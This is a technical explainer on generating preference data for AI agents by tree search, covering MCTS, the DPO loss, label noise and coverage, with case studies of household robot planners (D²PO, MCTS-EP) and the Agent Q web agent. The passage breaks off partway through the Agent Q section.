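# Generating preference data by tree search in an environment, and the risks of narrow coverage and wrong labels

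## How trying out actions yields preferred and rejected examples

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model, and their actions are short pieces of text, such as an instruction to a household robot, a click on a web page or a command in a terminal. An agent's environment is whatever it acts on and observes. A simulator is an artificial environment, which developers can usually reset or copy.

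Developers train agents on examples of better and worse behaviour, and an agent can produce these examples itself. It tries several actions from the same situation, follows each one to see how the task ends, and records the action that did best as preferred and the others as rejected. This requires a way to return the agent to the same situation before each attempt, and a check at the end of whether the task succeeded. It doesn't require demonstrations or a more capable model to grade the attempts.

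### One score for a whole attempt

The model in training acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The agent draws an action from the policy, gets an observation, and repeats this until the task ends. The complete sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. Often the only feedback is an outcome reward, a score given at the end of the trajectory, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

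An outcome reward does not show which step mattered, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and dozens of correct moves afterwards. The attempt fails, and a training method that works with whole trajectories penalizes every action in it equally. Likewise, a clumsy step in a successful attempt is rewarded as much as the good ones. Over enough attempts these errors average out, since bad steps occur more often in failures than in successes, but the averaging is slow. Agent tasks run from ten to over a hundred turns, and Zhang estimates that at a hundred turns the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than in a single-turn task.

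### Demonstrations, stronger models and search

One remedy is to show the agent what to do at every step. An expert demonstration is a successful trajectory from a person, a scripted planner or another source that the developer takes as correct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate these demonstrations by raising the probability of each action in them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the result as an apprentice policy that mimics an expert. A demonstration contains only the expert's actions, so it provides no rejected actions and doesn't show the apprentice what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Demonstrations also require a source that can already do the task well.

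A developer can also ask a more capable model which of two actions is better, or have it score each step before anyone knows the outcome. Such labels are now routine for chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training consist of a leading model's ratings of other models' outputs. This method requires no simulator, but each label is the model's opinion of an action, given without observing what the action leads to.

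In search, the agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the label is based on how the attempt ends rather than on an opinion of the action. This requires many attempts, most of which serve only to measure one choice. Search also doesn't help if the policy always fails, because then no action looks better than any other, so a round of SFT on demonstrations often comes first.

### Searching from a shared starting point

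An agent can try several actions from one situation, then several more from each resulting situation. The attempts share a beginning and then branch, forming a tree in which each node is a situation and each edge leaving it is an action. Actions leaving the same node are siblings. Because siblings share the same past, a difference in their outcomes cannot come from anything that happened earlier. *VICT* (2026), a paper on a rival approach to credit assignment, acknowledges that this sampling method exposes local preferences.

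The simplest procedure is breadth-first search, which tries every candidate action at one depth before going a level deeper. It explores all branches equally and soon requires too much computation. For example, five candidates at each of ten steps produce almost ten million complete paths.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its effort unevenly. It repeats a cycle of four phases, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out for language models. In the selection phase the search walks down from the top of the tree, choosing at each node the action with the highest value of

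$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. $Q(s,a)$ is the action value, the expected reward after taking $a$ in $s$, which the search estimates by the average outcome so far. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ counts how many times the search has tried $a$ there. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with few tries, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the expansion phase adds one or more new nodes. In a rollout, the policy then continues from a new node to the end of the task. Finally, the search backs up the outcome by updating the counts and averages of every action on the path it took.

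For example, suppose the search has tried actions A, B and C four times each at one node, and they have led to success in 3, 1 and 0 of their rollouts. With $c = 1$, each action has a bonus of 0.79, so A has the highest score, 1.54, and is tried next. If A then fails three times in a row, its score drops to 1.05. B's score has meanwhile risen to 1.07, because an action's bonus grows while others are tried, so the search returns to B.

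Anthony and colleagues define an action's value as the expected reward from taking the action and then following a given policy. The value therefore depends on the policy as well as the action. A step that would succeed for a skilled agent can score badly for an agent that mishandles later steps, and its score may change as training improves the policy.

This method assumes that the agent can return to an earlier state. According to Zhang, if the developer restores the same state before each of two actions and applies the same policy and scoring rule afterwards, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of how much better one action is than the other. Matching two situations by their text history alone does not guarantee this. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip. The recorded action always matches the flip and always succeeds, so the log has no outcomes for the other action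 and would be the same whether the recorded action helps or harms.

In a board game, restoring the state means copying the position. A software tool or a website also has files, running processes and server records to restore, and several recent systems handle these. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software-engineering agents, saves the file system after every turn, together with what the agent had seen up to then. It forbids background processes, so whatever persists between turns is on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves the contents of memory, does so while the agent waits for the model's next response, and can return to an earlier node within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) extends checkpointing to remote services that have no checkpoint function. The speed of restoring a state affects the data as well as the computing resources needed. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that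 when going back means relaunching a tool from a saved file, the agent either explores fewer alternatives or uses a lot of time and memory.

### From outcomes to preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two actions or trajectories from the same starting point, one preferred and one rejected. To get pairs from the node above, the developer sets a minimum gap between action values, say 0.5. A has a value of 0.75, B of 0.25 and C of 0. That gives two pairs, A over B and A over C. B and C differ by only 0.25, which one lucky rollout could produce, so the developer discards that pair.

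SFT could use nothing here except A. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the information that B and C did worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to people's preferences and then train the policy to score well on it. For one pair, the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

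$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and training averages it over all pairs. For an agent, $x$ is the situation: the task and everything the agent has done and seen so far. The preferred action is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy from before DPO began, typically the model that came out of SFT. Each fraction thus measures how far the probability of an action has moved since the start. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

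Lambert derives the formula line by line. The derivation starts from the goal of maximizing reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference policy. The best policy for that goal multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the fraction above, plus a term that is the same for every action in a given situation. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences, sets the probability that one option beats another to $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The common term cancels in that difference, leaving the expression inside the loss. DPO therefore fits a reward model that is represented only by a ratio of probabilities.

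For the pair A over B with $\beta = 0.1$, both fractions equal 1 before training, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If A's probability then rises by a factor of 1.5 and B's falls to 0.8 times its old value, the difference between the two logarithms is 0.63. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.063, $\sigma$ of that is 0.516, and the loss falls to about 0.662. With $\beta = 1$, the same shift would reduce the loss to 0.43. A large $\beta$ therefore makes the pair's effect on training fade while the policy is still near the reference, whereas a small one lets training move the policy much further.

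The loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions. If A's probability had fallen to 0.75 of its old value and B's to 0.4, the loss would still be 0.662, even though the agent would choose the good action less often than before. Lambert calls this preference displacement and reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that is absent from the training data. The practical effect remains unclear, but the possibility is a concern for agents because nobody has tried those actions.

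### From Go to reasoning steps

The practice of training a policy on the results of its own search comes from board games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) recount in *AlphaGo Zero* that early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from thousands of human games. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its neural network guided a search, and training then taught the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next round. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It evaluated positions with the network instead of rollouts.

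Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same loop, named it Expert Iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. They trained one network to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on shares played better by about 50 points on the Elo rating scale. The shares preserve near ties, so training lightly penalizes confusing two good moves and severely penalizes a blunder. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), has the same kind of target. Requiring a minimum gap between action values is a cruder way to handle near ties, since it discards them.

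In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xie, Goyal and colleagues applied the loop to language models and replaced imitation of the search with DPO. Each action was a step in the written solution of a problem. There was no outside environment, and the state was the text so far, so returning to an earlier state was trivial. At each depth of the tree, they paired the sibling steps with the highest and lowest action values as preferred and rejected examples. They trained on these pairs, then searched again with the updated policy. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a self-evaluation score, which was the probability the model assigned to "correct" when judging its own partial solution.

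They also softened the labels. Their loss treats each pair as having some probability of being the wrong way round, calculated from visit counts. If the search visited the preferred step three times as often as the rejected one, that probability is one quarter. If it visited both equally often, as in the A, B and C example, the probability is one half, and the model learns no preference from the pair. The scheme relies on MCTS having already concentrated its visits on the better branches.

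Mistral-7B, a small model even then, improved from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 28.9% to 32.2% on the competition problems of MATH. It is harder to tell how much the step-by-step pairs contributed to these gains. On a test of commonsense questions, training on them gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for pairs of whole answers, but on MATH the whole-answer pairs did slightly better, at 32.9%. The self-evaluation was also less independent than its name suggests, because its prompt included a reference answer. When Xie and colleagues removed that answer, the model's scores on MATH separated right from wrong no better than chance.

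By August 2026, when Wei, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, producing training data had become one of the two standard uses of tree search with language models, along with finding better answers at inference time. They judged that search works best where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

### Label noise and coverage

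Label noise means preference or correctness labels that are wrong, whether at random or systematically. Random errors come from small samples. If two actions each lead to success exactly half the time, four rollouts of each will still show a gap of 0.5 or more in about 29% of cases, and the developer will store a preference where none exists. Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the action being tested. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists later actions, the environment's responses and the length of the trajectory among the things that affect the final score. More rollouts reduce random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a success check that accepts a half-finished task, because every repetition reproduces them.

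Coverage is how much of the range of situations and good actions the training data contains. A search compares only the actions it tried. If the best move at the node above was some action D that the policy never proposed, the pairs A over B and A over C are both correct, but training still steers the agent toward A instead of D. The pairs also leave out situations that no attempt reached. Bad actions can be missing too. Xie and colleagues prove a theorem about the extreme case, where the pairs come from a fixed policy that almost never produces a certain bad answer, while the policy in training favours it. Probably no pair then marks that answer as rejected, and the loss can reach its minimum with the bad answer as probable as before. Sampling afresh from the current policy in every round removes this particular failure, because an answer that the policy favours will eventually appear in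 a pair.

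## Household robot planners trained in a simulator

To put a cooked apple in the fridge, a household robot needs a plan: find the apple, pick it up, find the microwave, open it, and so on. A planner is the program that chooses these steps, while separate controllers move the wheels and the arm. Researchers often train planners in simulated homes, where mistakes cause no real damage.

Two systems from 2025, D²PO and MCTS-EP, trained planners on preference pairs from a tree search in a simulated home. Both mainly used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two systems use different methods to label the better action, so they are likely to get different labels wrong.

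### The simulated home

AI2-THOR is a simulator with 120 near-photorealistic kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) presented it in *AI2-THOR* as a cheap substitute for experiments on real robots, which can damage themselves and their surroundings. An agent sends the simulator a command, such as opening the microwave, and the command fails if the microwave is out of reach. After each command, the simulator returns an image and the state of every object the agent can interact with. A program can therefore check where an apple is, and what has happened to it, without interpreting the image.

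*ALFRED* (2019) added household tasks to AI2-THOR. People wrote about 25,000 instructions for the tasks, and a planning program produced demonstrations of how to carry them out. Researchers have since built several benchmarks on these tasks. *UniETP* (2026), a paper on household planning, still includes two of them, ALFWorld and LoTa-Bench, in its overview of the field.

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a text game to match each visual task. The benchmark has 3,553 training tasks of six types, plus 140 test tasks in rooms that also appear in training and 134 in new rooms. Its commands are broad, so an agent holding an apple at the microwave can heat the apple with a single command.

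*LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compares language models as household planners. It requires smaller steps and uses text rather than images. Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025) extended it to images as VoTa-Bench in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*. In VoTa-Bench, the planner gets a goal and a first-person view of the room. After each action it gets a new view and feedback on whether the action worked, and it has 25 steps to complete the task. Heating something and putting it in its place takes about 18 steps on average. VoTa-Bench has 549 test tasks in "seen" rooms, which have the same layouts as in training, and 646 in "unseen" rooms, which have new layouts.

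### How D²PO builds a preference pair

D²PO, short for dual preference optimization, is the training method that Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, in March 2025. Its search starts with a task from ALFRED's training set. In each situation that the search explores, the following happens:

1. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text, proposes five actions. Each proposal consists of a short piece of reasoning, an action and an object, such as "open" and "microwave".
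2. The simulator tries each action. The action gets 5 points if the simulator can execute it and 0 if it cannot.
3. GPT-4o, a more capable model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores each action from 0 to 5 for its progress toward the goal. GPT-4o sees the goal, the earlier steps, the action, whether it worked, and an image of the room afterwards.
4. The search averages the two numbers and keeps the action if the average is at least 3.75.
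5. The search then repeats these steps in every situation that a kept action leads to. It works breadth-first, down to a maximum depth of 25 steps.

An action that the simulator cannot execute averages 2.5 at most, so it always fails the threshold. An executable action that GPT-4o scores 2 averages 3.5 and also fails, while one that it scores 3 averages 4.0 and passes. Wang and colleagues describe the threshold slightly differently, as removing executable actions that score below 2. By their own numbers it removes those that score exactly 2 as well. This matters because GPT-4o's instructions reserve a score of 2 for redundant steps, such as finding the same object twice in a row. (The instructions also use a scale from 1 to 5 rather than 0 to 5, but this doesn't change which actions pass.)

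The threshold also makes breadth-first search practical. If two of the five candidates meet it at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 paths instead of almost ten million.

When a path reaches the goal, the method traces it back to the start, marking each action on the path as preferred and its sibling actions as rejected. In one example from the paper, the goal is to put a cooked apple in the fridge, and the agent has already picked up the apple and found the microwave. The preferred action is to open the microwave. A rejected sibling is to find the fridge, with the reasoning that the agent has the apple and now needs somewhere to put it, but the apple is still raw and has to be cooked first. Each training example includes the reasoning, so training raises or lowers the probability of the reasoning and the action together.

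This search can solve tasks that the model cannot solve alone. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B completed none of VoTa-Bench's cleaning, heating or cooling tasks. The search draws five proposed actions at every step and drops the bad ones, so it found enough successful paths for Wang and colleagues to balance the training data across all task types. It still depends on at least one of the five actions being useful.

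D²PO relies less on outcomes than MCTS does, because it has no rollouts and never estimates an action's chance of success. Actions on paths that reach the goal become the preferred ones, but GPT-4o's scores largely determine which paths the search follows. If GPT-4o gives a necessary step a 2, the search abandons that branch without testing whether it reaches the goal.

### Training on predicted consequences

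The "dual" in the method's name refers to a further set of pairs about what happens after an action. The model gets an image of the current situation and the action from the successful path, and has to describe what will follow. The preferred answer describes the actual result, and the rejected answers describe the results of the sibling actions. When the action is opening the microwave, the preferred description has the microwave open with a blue plate inside and the apple still in the agent's hand. The rejected one has a fridge in view, with a display reading -15.

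GPT-4o writes these descriptions from the simulator's object records and images. Its style differs from Qwen's, and a model could learn to prefer one style without learning anything about kitchens. To reduce this problem, the model must first reproduce GPT-4o's description of the current situation and then predict the next one.

The total loss adds the two parts together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$$

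Both terms have the same form as the DPO loss. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ the model compares actions, and in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$ it compares descriptions of the next situation. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, so the two count equally.

A world model is a model trained to predict the result of an action. Other systems use a world model while planning, which takes extra time at every step. D²PO uses the prediction task only in training. The planner then chooses actions directly, so any benefit must come from what the model learned about consequences.

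These pairs also have an advantage that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. The rejected description is usually wrong even if the rejected action was a good one. For example, finding the fridge may be a good move, but a description of its result is wrong if the agent opened the microwave. An exception is when GPT-4o describes the results of two actions in nearly the same way.

### What the training achieved

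The main experiments used 4,500 SFT samples and 15,000 DPO samples. There are more DPO samples because one preferred action can have several rejected siblings. Wang and colleagues trained three models, each with SFT on the successful paths and then with either ordinary DPO on the action pairs or D²PO on both kinds of pair. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version completed.

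| Model | Rooms | SFT | DPO | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | seen | 44.63 | 53.92 | 58.11 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | unseen | 50.77 | 57.59 | 61.46 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | seen | 41.35 | 49.54 | 54.83 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | unseen | 48.14 | 58.82 | 61.61 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | seen | 42.99 | 46.08 | 51.18 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | unseen | 50.31 | 52.32 | 57.59 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from SFT. Qwen2-VL-7B completed 5.83% of tasks in seen rooms before training and 44.63% after SFT. The action pairs added another 9 points and the prediction pairs 4 more. For Llama, the action pairs added only 3 points and the prediction pairs 5. One possible reason is that Qwen proposed all the rejected actions, and Llama may make different mistakes. But LLaVA also learned from Qwen's mistakes and gained 8 points, which counts against this explanation.

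All three models unexpectedly did better in unseen rooms than in seen ones. The larger share of easy tasks in the unseen set explains little of the difference. When the Qwen planner's results in unseen rooms are weighted by the seen set's mix of task types, its success rate is still about 61%. Success on cooling tasks in particular was 69% in unseen rooms, compared with 44% in seen ones. The unseen layouts were apparently no harder, so these tests show that the planner can work in unfamiliar rooms, but they give little evidence of how it would handle more difficult ones. The task types and the simulator were also the same as in training.

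GPT-4o completed 14.39% of tasks in seen rooms, or 23.50% when its prompt included five worked examples. A much smaller model thus outperformed the model that had graded its training data. This is less surprising given that GPT-4o judged each action after seeing its result, whereas a planner has to choose beforehand. Unlike GPT-4o, the small model had also trained on thousands of examples from this simulator.

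Trained planners kept an advantage over later general models. *TGPO* (2026) trained a household planner on subgoals that a program can verify, then compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The planner completed 70.3% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark whose tasks and environments differ considerably from the planner's training data. That was 61% more than the best general model tested. However, GPT-5 ran without extra reasoning effort and Gemini on a low setting, so the comparison may understate what those models could do.

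Wang and colleagues also report gains in efficiency, measured by a score that gives full credit for a success no longer than the expert demonstration and half credit for one that takes twice as many steps. On seen tasks, the Qwen planner's score rose from 40.33 after SFT to 53.33 after D²PO. Almost all of this gain came from completing more tasks, since the average credit per completed task (the score divided by the success rate) rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

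Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to sort the Qwen planner's errors in seen rooms by type. Dependency errors, such as putting down a plate that the robot never picked up, fell from 212 after SFT to 157 after DPO and 141 after D²PO. Unnecessary actions fell from 141 to 93 and then 78. Affordance errors, which include handling an object the wrong way or trying to use one that isn't there, fell only from 144 to 141 and then 128. DPO on the action pairs therefore taught the planner much more about the order of steps than about what the robot can do with each object.

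Wang and colleagues repeated the training with four amounts of data, from 2,000 SFT and 6,000 DPO samples to 15,000 SFT and 50,000 DPO samples. D²PO improved at first, then levelled off or declined slightly. They suspect overfitting, because the DPO samples come from the same searches as the SFT samples. If they are right, the larger datasets add examples but not many new situations, which is a coverage problem. Systematically wrong labels could produce a similar plateau, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

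The SFT baseline in these experiments also learned from search data, so the results show that adding rejected actions improves on imitating the search's successes alone. They don't show that search data is better than expert demonstrations, because no version of the planner was trained on human demonstrations or on the existing ones from ALFRED's planning program.

### What "without human annotation" leaves in

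Wang and colleagues describe their data collection as free of human annotation, which is true of the preference labels, since nobody compared actions by hand. But several other parts of the process depend on people or on a stronger model.

The tasks come from ALFRED. For each demonstration, at least three paid online workers wrote instructions, and other workers checked them. ALFRED also includes coded goal conditions, which a program uses to check whether the robot has finished. If the task is to put a cold apple on the dinner table, the apple must be chilled and on that table. Someone had to write the rules that define these conditions and the simulator's rules about which actions are possible.

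Some of this work can be automated. Wang and colleagues suggest writing formal goals and having a language model turn them into instructions. In AI2-THOR, *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025) similarly generates instructions from templates and uses the simulator's records of each room to work out the key actions.

Templates may be a poor substitute for people's own words, though. Shridhar and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with an agent trained on template goals. In the visual version, it completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones. When the goals were in people's own words, the rates fell to 8% and 3%. Their agent was much weaker than a current language model, which would probably handle varied wording better.

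GPT-4o's contribution is harder to replace. The search uses its scores to choose which executable actions to follow, and it writes every description in the prediction pairs. The labels therefore come from a stronger model, although the simulator's checks constrain them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o because they considered other models that take images too weak as critics, and they acknowledge the extra computation. They also describe the learning algorithm as independent of the simulator's records. This is true of the finished planner, which needs only images and text, but GPT-4o had those records when it wrote the descriptions. A team collecting such data with a real robot would need another way to determine what each action changed.

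### When a good action ends up rejected

Many household tasks have several good solutions. *MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a clean pan on the table in a home with several pans. An expert might take one from the countertop, but a pan from somewhere else would work just as well.

Suppose D²PO's search is working on this task in a kitchen with one clean pan on the counter and another in a cabinet. Two of the five proposals are to pick up the pan on the counter and to open the cabinet. The simulator can execute both, and GPT-4o should give both a reasonable score, so the search follows both branches. If the method then traces back the path that used the pan on the counter, it marks opening the cabinet as rejected. The method doesn't check whether a sibling action also leads to the goal.

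The effect depends on whether the method traces back one successful path or all of them, which Wang and colleagues don't specify. If it traces both, the data contains the pair counter over cabinet and also the pair cabinet over counter. Let $z$ be the amount by which training has shifted the model toward the counter, measured as in the DPO loss. The two pairs together have the loss

$$-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)$$

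which is smallest at $z = 0$. The pairs cancel out, and the model keeps whatever relative preference it had before. If the method traces only the path through the counter, nothing balances the first pair, and training pushes the model away from the cabinet.

DPO treats this pair the same way as one where the rejected action ruins the task, even though the rejected action here was nearly as good. The planner may still do well in this kitchen, since looking on the counter works. But it could also learn that opening cabinets is a bad way to look for pans, and then fail in a kitchen where the only clean pan is in a cabinet. Wang and colleagues chose DPO partly because they expected relative preferences to keep the model open to different solutions, and labels like this one work against that aim.

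In a milder example from the paper, the SFT planner has to put a warm plate in a cabinet and operates the microwave before it has found the plate. It still completes the task, but takes more steps than the D²PO planner. As a rejected action, this inefficient step would be labeled the same as one that made the task impossible.

Wang and colleagues do not measure how often valid alternatives are labelled as rejected actions. D²PO beat SFT with all three models, so these errors did not outweigh the benefit of the correct labels. GPT-4o has already scored every sibling, so a developer might remove some of the errors by keeping only pairs in which the preferred action scored clearly higher. This would discard pairs with similar scores, such as the two pans, but the labels would depend even more on GPT-4o's scores.

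### How MCTS-EP ranks the same choices

MCTS-EP (September 2025) ranks sibling actions by their estimated values. It starts with SFT on a small set of expert trajectories so that the model produces valid commands. In each later round, it uses the current policy to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, then trains the policy with SFT on the successful trajectories and with DPO on pairs of sibling actions.

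In the selection phase, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{1 + N(s,a)}}$$

Unlike the standard formula, this one multiplies the exploration bonus by $\pi(a \mid s)$, the policy's probability of choosing the action. Suppose $c$ is 1, and the search has visited a situation 12 times and tried two of its actions 4 times each. If the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, their bonuses are 0.93 and 0.08. The search therefore mostly tries actions that the policy already favours. This saves time if the policy is roughly right, but the search is slow to discover that an unlikely action is good.

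A critic, also a language model, decides whether a new situation is worth expanding. If it is, the policy plays the task out from there, taking its most probable action at every step. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it completes part of it and 0 otherwise. The search then passes the reward back up the path, discounting it along the way so that later successes count for less.

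For DPO, Xu and colleagues pair any two sibling actions whose values differ and label the one with the higher value as preferred. They set no minimum gap, so a difference of 0.01 produces a pair just as a difference of 0.9 does, even though small differences from so few rollouts may be noise.

In the example of the two pans, both actions now get credit for leading to success, but the discount gives a higher value to whichever pan is quicker to fetch, so the slower option becomes the rejected one. Xu and colleagues don't report their discount factor. If it were 0.95 per step, a success 8 steps away would be worth 0.66 and one 12 steps away 0.54. The label is correct about speed and would be misleading only if the model learned that the slower option fails. MCTS-EP also keeps every successful trajectory for SFT, so the model is still trained on examples of fetching the other pan.

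The reported timing used modest search settings, with three candidate actions per situation, three simulations and a maximum depth of 10. With an 8-billion-parameter model, each ALFWorld task took 4 minutes on two A100 graphics processors and produced 87 trajectories for SFT and 28 preference pairs. At that speed, searching all 3,553 training tasks once would take about ten days on the same hardware, and every new round requires a new search.

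The depth limit may also affect coverage. Tasks of finding and placing two objects took the finished visual planner 15.3 steps on average. If the limit counts from the start of the task, the search could rarely have completed one. These tasks had the lowest success rate, at 50%, though Xu and colleagues did not test whether the limit was the cause.

### What the pairs added

MCTS-EP completed 92% of tasks in the text version of ALFWorld and 87% in the visual version. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the training and retested the planner to find out what produced these results.

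Without DPO, success in visual ALFWorld stayed at 87%, but the average number of steps rose from 9.9 to 11.8. The preference pairs helped the planner finish in fewer steps but didn't make it more reliable. This fits how the search labels the pairs, because its discount favors shorter routes. Xu and colleagues credit DPO with improving the model's common sense about where to look for things, which is compatible with this explanation.

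Without SFT on the successes that the search found, the success rate fell by 34 points to 53%. Xu and colleagues say they trained this version on expert trajectories alone, with no search phase, so it probably had no preference pairs either. If so, the drop measures the value of the search as a whole. Most of that value seems to come from imitating the successful attempts, since removing only DPO did not lower the success rate.

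The pairs mattered more in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Training on expert trajectories alone gave an average reward of 0.61. Adding the search's successes raised it to 0.68, and adding DPO on the pairs raised it to 0.81. Xu and colleagues argue that the pairs help because the shop allows many possible actions, and training on the pairs suppresses the poor ones.

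In VoTa-Bench, DPO on action pairs raised success by 2 to 11 points beyond SFT on the search's successes, compared with no gain in visual ALFWorld. This may be partly because VoTa-Bench uses smaller steps. ALFWorld has a single command for heating, while a VoTa-Bench planner has to put the opening, closing and switching on in the right order, and dependency errors were among the errors DPO reduced most. The ALFWorld planner also had less room for improvement, since SFT alone had reached 87%, compared with 41% to 51% in VoTa-Bench. Because the SFT scores were so different, the final scores do not show that MCTS-EP is the better method.

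A third system had less success with preference pairs. In *SEEA-R1*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran MCTS in ALFWorld and compared three ways of training on the results, using the same number of samples for each. DPO and SFT both did worse than a form of reinforcement learning that uses the scores of all the siblings at once. In the visual version of ALFWorld, their planner reached 36% with that method, while a version trained with SFT and DPO reached 11%. MCTS-EP, which reached 87%, used a different base model and search and started from expert trajectories, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

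Tian and colleagues also tested their planners on EmbodiedEval, a benchmark not used in training that covers navigation, object handling and questions about simulated scenes. The base model completed 18.29% of the tasks. After training on search data from ALFWorld, the SFT and DPO versions each completed 16.77%, and the reinforcement learning version completed 19.88%. The differences are small, but neither imitation (SFT) nor preference pairs (DPO) improved performance on these other kinds of task.

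*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared DPO with the same family of reinforcement learning for training a planner, but here DPO had the higher success rate, 0.21 compared with 0.18. The paper's explanation is that the planner only needs to learn which of several plans is best for a given instruction, and that DPO ignores the size of the reward, which varies a lot between instructions.

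## A web agent that learned from simulated shopping and live bookings

Unlike a simulated kitchen, most websites can't be reset to an earlier state on command. After an agent books a table or sends a message, reloading the page won't undo the change to the site's records.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to train web agents. The paper, from the start-up MultiOn and Stanford University, appeared in August, several months before the household planners D²PO and MCTS-EP. One agent learned to shop in WebShop, the simulated store where Xu and colleagues later tested MCTS-EP. Another learned to reserve tables on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site.

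### Searching over web pages

At each step, the agent receives the current page as text and a record of its earlier actions. The record leaves out earlier pages because the code of one page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The agent then writes its reasoning, a browser command such as a click, and a short explanation. At the first step, it also writes a plan. Only the command affects the site, but training covers the whole output, as in D²PO, because the agent's later decisions depend on what it wrote earlier.

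The search treats each page, together with the record of actions, as a node in a tree:

1. The policy proposes a fixed number of actions for the current page.
2. A critic ranks the proposals. It picks the action that looks most useful for the task, removes it from the list, picks the best of the rest, and continues until it has ranked them all.
3. The search chooses an action with a formula close to the standard one for MCTS. The browser carries out the action, and the resulting page becomes a new node.
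4. After a rollout from that page, the search backs up a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The critic is the same base model as the policy with a different prompt, and it stayed frozen while the policy trained. It guides the search when outcomes can't, such as early on, when every action value is zero, or in long tasks, where many rollouts fail because of one small mistake. Agent Q's critic ranks actions before the browser executes them, whereas in D²PO, GPT-4o scored each action after seeing its result. The critic's ranking is therefore a prediction by a model no more capable than the one being trained.

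### Combining two estimates of an action's value

To label the pairs, Putta and colleagues average the evidence from the search with the critic's opinion:

$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the current page and the record of actions, and $a$ is an action. $\tilde{Q}$ is the average outcome the search found, $\hat{Q}$ is an estimate derived from the critic's ranking, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Two sibling actions form a preference pair only if the search tried both and their combined values differ by at least a set threshold.

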